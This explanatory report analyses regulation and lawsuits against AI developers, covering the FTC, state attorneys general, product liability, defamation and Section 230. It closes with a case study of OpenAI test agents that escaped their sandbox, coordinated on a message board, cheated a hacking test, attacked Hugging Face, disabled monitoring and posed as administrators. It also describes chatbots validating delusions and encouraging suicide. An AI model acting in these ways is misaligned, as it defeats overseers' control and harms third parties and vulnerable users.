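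A woman shown in one of the pictures can herself complain under the GDPR or its British equivalent, because a photograph of her is personal data. In the United States, since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The FTC enforces this requirement. But the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it may not cover a fake picture of her in a bikini.

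### The Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can report a company on the FTC's website. The FTC adds the report to a database that law enforcement agencies across the country can search, but it doesn't resolve individual complaints or have to reply to them.

The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can order a company to stop, to delete data it collected improperly and to accept outside assessments for years. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models as well as the photographs used to develop them. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

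On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The owner of a website that an OpenAI model broke into may never have bought anything from OpenAI. A consumer agency is more used to examining what a company like OpenAI told its customers about safety, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials.

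The FTC had begun the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic was presenting its shares to investors that day. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), it had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and "model design changes", and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

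Anthropic has some reason to suspect a political motive, given its fight with the Pentagon. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Trump administration's AI task force. But OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents, and the FTC told Curi that it had also called people at other AI companies to testify. Individual complainants can expect the FTC's priorities to depend partly on who is president. The FTC also sent OpenAI a long demand in 2023 that covered false statements about real people, and that inquiry doesn't appear to have led to charges.

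### Florida and the eight states

State attorneys general enforce their states' laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Any resident can send a complaint, and some offices will forward it to the company and ask for a reply. The attorney general decides whether to sue and doesn't need to wait for a victim to come forward. If there is a lawsuit, a court can impose a penalty for each violation, order the company to change its practices and sometimes make it return money to consumers.

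Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot when it sued Character.AI in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Altman personally.

WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the first page of Florida's complaint reproduces OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and adds the footnote "Not so". Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children who were considering suicide. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent.

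Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 children's accounts as one violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

Eleven days later, a coalition of 42 attorneys general led by New York subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena covered advertising, the handling of minors and health data, and the model's sycophancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

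On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they weren't. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They argue that whistleblowers' warnings should have alerted OpenAI to the danger. They also say the model's flattery and imitation of emotion are ways to make users dependent on it.

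In a second claim, the states allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana brings this claim under its privacy law. Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California filed a lawsuit about that testing a month later.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that they are seeking fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on tests of advanced models.

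*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry rather than one company. These protections may help OpenAI in court, but it introduced many of them after the events in some of the complaints, and they can't prove that its earlier claims were true.

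Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, even though a Republican president is trying to limit state regulation of AI. The suits rely largely on general consumer laws, so a federal law blocking state AI rules might not affect them.

A single complaint seldom leads to a suit like this. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, joined other states in a warning letter to AI companies in December 2025, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Iowa sued ten months later. Its chief deputy attorney general, Blankinship, recommended hiring a private law firm for a contingent fee, normally a share of any money the state wins. This lets a small state take on a rich company, but it also gives the lawyers a reason to value penalties above safeguards. The case could take years. The states' litigation against Meta, which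 42 attorneys general joined in 2023, did not settle until August 2026.

### Why deception is easier to prove than bad design

Suppose the developer of Larkspur 3, the invented chatbot that agreed with a paranoid user in 68% of test conversations, had advertised it as safe for people with mental illness. To prove deception, an attorney general would mainly need the advertisement, test results like these and an argument that the claim mattered to customers. The attorney general often wouldn't have to identify a victim, and the court wouldn't have to decide how a chatbot should work.

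Without the advertisement, the attorney general would have to show that the design itself was unlawful. Under the FTC's test for unfairness, which many states use in some form, that means proving that the memory feature does substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The developer would call experts to testify about the millions of people who find the feature useful. It might also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech, a defence that doesn't cover misleading advertising.

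The FTC's recent record fits this pattern. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay for falsely promising that its chatbot could substitute for a lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making that claim without evidence. That December, the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, whose alleged fault was providing a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. It decided that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements.

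Like SB 53, this perversely leaves a company less exposed if it says less about safety. A competitor that had the same 68% failure rate but had never mentioned safety would face only the harder claim. The eight states' evidence against OpenAI includes its nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

A developer that says little about safety can still deceive people by leaving out an important fact, and the states argue that even OpenAI's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ made ChatGPT look safer than it was. A company that wants to sell to parents and schools also has to tell them something about safety. But a developer that loses a deception case may be able to comply by withdrawing the misleading statement, without changing the model.

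Laws about the product itself can apply even if a company makes no safety claims. Nebraska's attorney general is suing under one such law, the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, and two consumer protection laws, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Florida's suit includes negligence and product liability claims, which it could have brought even if OpenAI had never called ChatGPT safe.

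## Suing a developer over a model's design

Private people can bring the same negligence and product liability claims that Florida brought against OpenAI. An injured user, a bystander or the family of someone who died can sue for compensation without persuading an attorney general to act. In the United States, where most such cases have begun, the claimant normally has to show that

- the model is a product, or the developer had a duty to take care,
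- the design was defective, or the developer was careless,
- the defect or carelessness caused the harm, and
- no immunity protects the developer.

Product liability is usually "strict", so a company is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A negligence claim depends on careless conduct, such as skipping a test that a sensible developer would have run. Most claimants argue both. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, the parents of the teenager Adam Raine allege a defective design and a failure to warn under strict liability, then allege both again as negligence.

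### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical things such as cars and ladders, and courts have hesitated to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass.

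A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Google similarly argued in May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, that a chatbot's changing answers are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Precedent partly supports the companies, since courts have typically seen software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

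The first important ruling went against the developer in a suit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the chatbot as a product, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed.

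That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check or a memory feature, but harder to apply to flattery. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is part of its design because it comes from training, but it shows only in what the chatbot tells people.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review Conway's ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it. If they do, claimants can still argue negligence, which applies to services as well as products.

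### Two tests for a defective design

California courts use two tests for a design defect, and a claimant can win under either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible.

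Suppose a man who fears that his neighbours are poisoning him uses Larkspur 3, the invented chatbot from the flaw report. It agrees with him, he stops drinking water, and he suffers kidney damage. In tests, Larkspur agreed with such a user in 68% of conversations when its memory feature was on and in 22% when it was off.

Under the first test, he would argue that nobody expects a helpful assistant to confirm a delusion. The developer would point to its warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. It would also argue that this is the wrong test, because California reserves it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and few users know how a memory feature affects a model's answers. The man would reply that jurors don't need to understand the engineering to know that the answer was dangerous.

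The second test depends more on evidence.

| Factor | The man's evidence | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | The chatbot agreed in 34 of 50 tests with memory on. | Few users hold such beliefs, and real users don't follow a script. |
| Seriousness | He has kidney damage, and another user might attack someone. | Most users with these fears never come to physical harm. |
| Safer design | A competitor with memory failed in only 8% of tests. | The competitor's memory stores less and is less useful. |
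| Drawbacks of the change | The developer could keep unfounded accusations out of memory. | The same filter might erase a woman's true account of an abusive partner. |

The developer's last answer is its strongest, since software can't easily distinguish a delusion from a real threat. The man could respond that the chatbot can store an accusation without treating it as true.

In California, once a claimant shows that a model's design caused their injury, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the test results.

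As an example of an alternative design, the Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that blocking was impossible. It could argue that blocking would be worse, because a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide may leave a desperate person without a referral to a helpline.

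The family's lawyer also accuses OpenAI of twice changing its Model Spec so that ChatGPT would engage in such conversations, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Users probably can't enforce a behaviour specification as a contract, but it may still help them in court as a dated record of what the company chose.

### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. Other families soon sued too.

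| Case | Who is suing | Filed | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The mother of a user who died | October 2024 | Settled, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | The parents of a user who died | August 2025 | Part of Proceeding 5431 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | The estate of a woman whose son, a user, killed her | December 2025 | Part of Proceeding 5431 |
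| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | The estate of that son, who then killed himself | December 2025 | Proceeding separately in federal court |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting cases | Victims, families and the Province of British Columbia | From April 2026 | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |
| Florida State University shooting case | A victim's widow | 2026 | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |

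Coordination Proceeding 5431 lets one judge in San Francisco manage similar cases from several California counties. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together 12 cases. The families who petitioned for coordination objected to these design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, persistent efforts to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability that can displace other people.

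OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines may have feared delay, since they had sued months before most of the others. The order also paused arguments over the complaints' legal adequacy until a new judge took over.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In July, lawyers told him they expected the roughly two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August Schulman approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee to lead the claimants' side. Bernard and Hendrix counted four more suits in October whose lawyers expect them to join the proceeding. By early December, the court did not appear to have set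 a trial date or decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT by breaking its rules, which required a parent's permission and prohibited using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. A manufacturer isn't normally responsible when someone removes the guard from a saw. But misuse is a full defence only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, so OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such use. A jury could still reduce the damages if it thought a user shared the blame.

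**Causation** is probably the hardest defence to overcome. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family replies that OpenAI has no explanation for his last hours, when they say ChatGPT encouraged him.

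A claimant doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, showing that it was a substantial factor is generally enough. Repeated tests can help link the design to the chatbot's answer. Of every 68 conversations in which Larkspur agrees with memory on, it would probably have agreed in about 22 with memory off, so memory accounts for the other 46, or 68% of them. That is above the 50% needed to show that something is more likely than not. If Larkspur had agreed in 40% of conversations with memory off, memory would account for only 28 of the 68, or 41%. Even with the higher figure, the man would still need other evidence, such as his messages and his doctors' testimony, to link the answer to his injury.

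OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which limit its liability. Since the 1960s, California courts have refused to let manufacturers use contracts to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers, but that rule applies only if ChatGPT is a product. California law also lets minors cancel most of their contracts. Developers may be unable to prove which terms a user accepted. Discussing a suit against xAI over deepfakes, the legal scholar Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about whether updated terms bind users, and that the details of the interface matter a great deal.

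**Free speech.** Character Technologies argued in January 2025 that the First Amendment protects media and technology companies from liability for allegedly harmful speech (George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). This argument has respectable precedents. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the family of a young man who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's music.

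A recent case against OpenAI shows why the argument should be taken seriously. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT led him to believe a person of good character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A publisher would almost certainly not be liable for a philosophy book that expressed the same ideas.

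But a book is the same for every reader, while a chatbot adapts to the teenager using it and can respond to signs that he is in danger. The family's claim is stronger if it focuses on whether OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to notice those signs than if it focuses on the philosophy. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage of Garcia's case. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt", and the settlement left the issue unresolved.

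### When a user hurts someone else

California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, when its Supreme Court reasoned that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. The victim of a chatbot user's violent crime has a harder case, because the developer can argue that the user freely chose to attack. The victim has to show that violence of this kind was foreseeable and that the chatbot contributed to it.

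In *First County Bank*, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT "validated and magnified" the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. In *Lyons*, a separate federal case, Soelberg's estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal court to pause *Lyons* until the state court had dealt with *First County Bank*, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state case would resolve all the issues in *Lyons*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

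The woman whose former partner used a chatbot to plan an attack could bring a claim like the one for Adams. She would have a fairly strong case if the chatbot had encouraged his belief that she deserved to be attacked or worked out when she would be alone. If the chatbot had only given him a bus timetable, she would find it hard to blame the attack on its design.

#### Must a developer warn the police?

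A victim may also argue that the developer knew about the danger and should have told someone. American law doesn't generally require people to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens.

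OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If his conversations looked like ordinary questions about guns and a university, that is a strong defence. It doesn't fully answer the widow's other allegation, that ChatGPT helped him plan, because a company can be liable for making an attack easier even if it had no duty to report it. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence to that allegation, which she disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

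The Tumbler Ridge cases are harder for OpenAI to defend because it can't as easily say that it was unaware of the danger. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in that small Canadian town. According to the families' claims, reported by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI had earlier flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not alert the police.

OpenAI replies that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" would. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also reports OpenAI's figures, according to which ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI show that ChatGPT did not readily assist the shooter, but the number of refusals also suggests that OpenAI's systems had many opportunities to detect a dangerous user.

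The best argument against a duty to warn is that it would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a developer screens a million users, ten of whom are planning violence. Its software catches nine and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. The police would receive nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones, many of them about novelists and people venting their anger. Users might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have advised them to get help. A court could avoid much of this harm by imposing a duty only when the company's own staff had reviewed an account and found a credible threat, but that would still give companies a reason to review fewer accounts.

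### When a model lies about someone

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first American defamation case against a generative AI company. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court let the case proceed in January 2024. OpenAI had argued that the journalist knew the answer was false and that its terms warned users about such errors, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

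Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown the required fault, and that he had no damages to recover. Wilson Sonsini (2025), which represented OpenAI in the case, calls these "multiple independent grounds". The journalist had quickly established that the story was wrong and never published it.

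The man a chatbot describes to strangers as a convicted thief might have a better chance of winning. He isn't a public figure, so he would normally have to prove only that the developer was careless. His case would be stronger still if an employer had rejected him because it believed the answer, and if he had already told the developer about the mistake. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of this kind. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that it lost customers after Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.

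Other cases have ended without a ruling on defamation. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist, but a federal court sent him to arbitration because he had accepted Microsoft's terms. People who consider themselves third parties may therefore have accepted a developer's terms years earlier, when they opened an account for another purpose.

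### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts on X that a man is a thief, the man can sue the stranger but generally not X. If Grok makes up the same accusation in answer to a question, no third party provided it, so Section 230 may not protect Grok's developer.

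The immunity doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, lawyers for a victim of the Florida State University shooting argue that this describes OpenAI because it develops the answers ChatGPT gives. A developer could reply that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to what the user typed. That argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, much as a search engine does, and weak when the false statement appears nowhere in the sources.

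Claims about a product's design can also fall outside Section 230 immunity. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their sons died in a high-speed car crash, blaming a filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were complaining about the filter, not anyone's post.

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the law may be less settled than that suggests. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many early cases rested on theories that don't depend on Section 230, and OpenAI did not use the defence against Walters. Developers may be avoiding it because they suspect they would lose, and a clear defeat on appeal would help every later claimant.

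### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, so European claimants will face fewer disputes over whether software is a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to bring their laws into line. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

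The new rules help claimants in several ways:

- Anyone who suffers a covered injury can sue, including a bystander, and medically recognised psychological harm counts.
- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm once the claimant shows that it is likely.
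- A developer can't use a contract to limit its liability.
- The developer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a violent user, also contributed.

The directive doesn't cover damage to a person's reputation or purely financial losses, so the woman who lost a $10,000 insurance payout because of a chatbot's mistake would still get nothing. In most countries, a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

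The directive may also leave open whether developers are liable for harm caused by a chatbot's words. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will probably compare their chatbots to the newspaper. Claimants can answer that the directive names AI systems, and that many of these systems only produce information.

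### What remains undecided

No American appeals court appears to have decided any of these points:

- whether a chatbot is a product
- whether its answers are speech that the First Amendment protects
- whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes itself
- whether a developer must warn anyone about a dangerous user

No jury appears to have decided whether training a chatbot to please its users is a design defect. The closest precedents are verdicts from March 2026, when juries in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to young users (Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). These verdicts show that jurors will blame a design for addictive or harmful use. But social media companies mostly arrange other people's posts, so they have a stronger claim than chatbot developers to immunity under Section 230 and a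 weaker claim that the content is their own speech.

### Lawsuits as a check on design

Lawsuits can address harms that no rule covers. No statute specified how ChatGPT should answer a man who suspected his mother, but her estate could still sue OpenAI. A suit can also have an effect long before a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it wanted to improve, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. OpenAI may already have been working on these changes, but the timing suggests the suit at least added urgency.

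Litigation is slow, however. Nearly 3,000 social media cases in Los Angeles were only approaching their second trial in September 2026, and the judge set the next round for March 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many ChatGPT cases, was removed from the product in February 2026. A verdict about it may come several model generations too late to change the product, though it could still affect how developers train new models.

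A plaintiff must also show a particular injury to a particular person. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly worse at thinking for themselves, none of them is likely to have a strong case. Even a clear dependency may not be enough. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive gambling design because the state's product liability law requires physical injury.

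Liability can also lead to overly cautious designs. A developer that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse every conversation about suicide or violence. People who found those conversations helpful would lose them, and they are unlikely to sue.

Litigation can reveal evidence that outsiders could not otherwise obtain. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. According to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI had not shown that secrecy outweighed the public's interest. If the parties had settled before that ruling, the records might have stayed private, as most of the evidence in Garcia's case probably will.

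Some claimants ask for more than money. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines asks the court to order safeguards that would protect other users. Claimants can also refuse to settle unless the developer changes the design or releases documents. But a developer will usually pay more if the claimant agrees to confidentiality, and a family facing years in court has good reasons to accept.

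## One case from start to finish: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face was not involved in the test and had no say in it. A safety committee, outside evaluators, federal and state investigators and a court have all become involved in the case, nearly all of them after the attack was over.

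### May to early July: the signs OpenAI missed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training experimental models it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents running on these models were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared internal system, which gradually became a message board. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission.

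Staff reportedly gave warnings before the attack. OpenAI has confirmed that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled the next problem didn't know about the message board. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down the shared system. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had created another board and were back online.

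More than six weeks passed between the first forbidden connection and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". California's Attorney General alleges in the state's lawsuit that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Missing them would be careless, but ignoring them would support the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The team's messages from late May should show whether it missed the signs or ignored them.

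The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have changed much, because an employee who saw an unexplained internet connection in May would have struggled to describe it as a specific danger of catastrophe.

### The attack and its discovery

The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve an answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that were stuck searched outside the test for solutions, including at Hugging Face.

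Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They continued because a public description of the test suggested that an answer alone might not earn full marks. OpenAI's version required only the answer, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The attack began around 11 July and, according to the state's complaint, lasted roughly two and a half days. The complaint, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), also alleges that about 1,200 agents used the message board, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, and they took around 17,600 hostile actions, or nearly five a minute. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. Agents also copied some private test data into a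 public dataset. A few agents declined to join, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a group of research computers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI says its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and then notified the company. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack several days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

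### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after it established the connection, and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later it added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as serious.

That was still much less than Hugging Face had published. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven-bullet update. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent report by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed.

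OpenAI deserves some credit for the August account, which includes the missed warnings and several other embarrassing facts. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of the attack, and METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. But these outside organisations became involved after the attack, and OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information outside the company.

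The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, oversaw the review and received regular briefings. No public evidence suggests that the committee knew about the agents' behaviour before 19 July. Its approval right covers safety and security in general, so it could probably have restricted an internal test, but only if someone had told it there was a problem. Paul Christiano, the member best qualified to recognise such a problem, did not join until September.

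That month, OpenAI disclosed further incidents and introduced a new disclosure process. The process was an improvement on irregular blog updates, but because OpenAI designed it, OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

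### Did SB 53 cover the attack?

The attack resembles all four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report under SB 53, but doesn't clearly meet the definition of any.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | Agents took control of some of OpenAI's research computers. | Any report that they reached the weights, or that anyone was hurt |
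| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents. | Any report of an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents repeatedly got around OpenAI's controls. | Possibly nothing, but OpenAI could dispute each element |

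OpenAI could argue that the clause about deception does not apply because evading a control is not the same as deceiving the developer. The state could answer that some agents posed as authorised administrators of OpenAI's systems.

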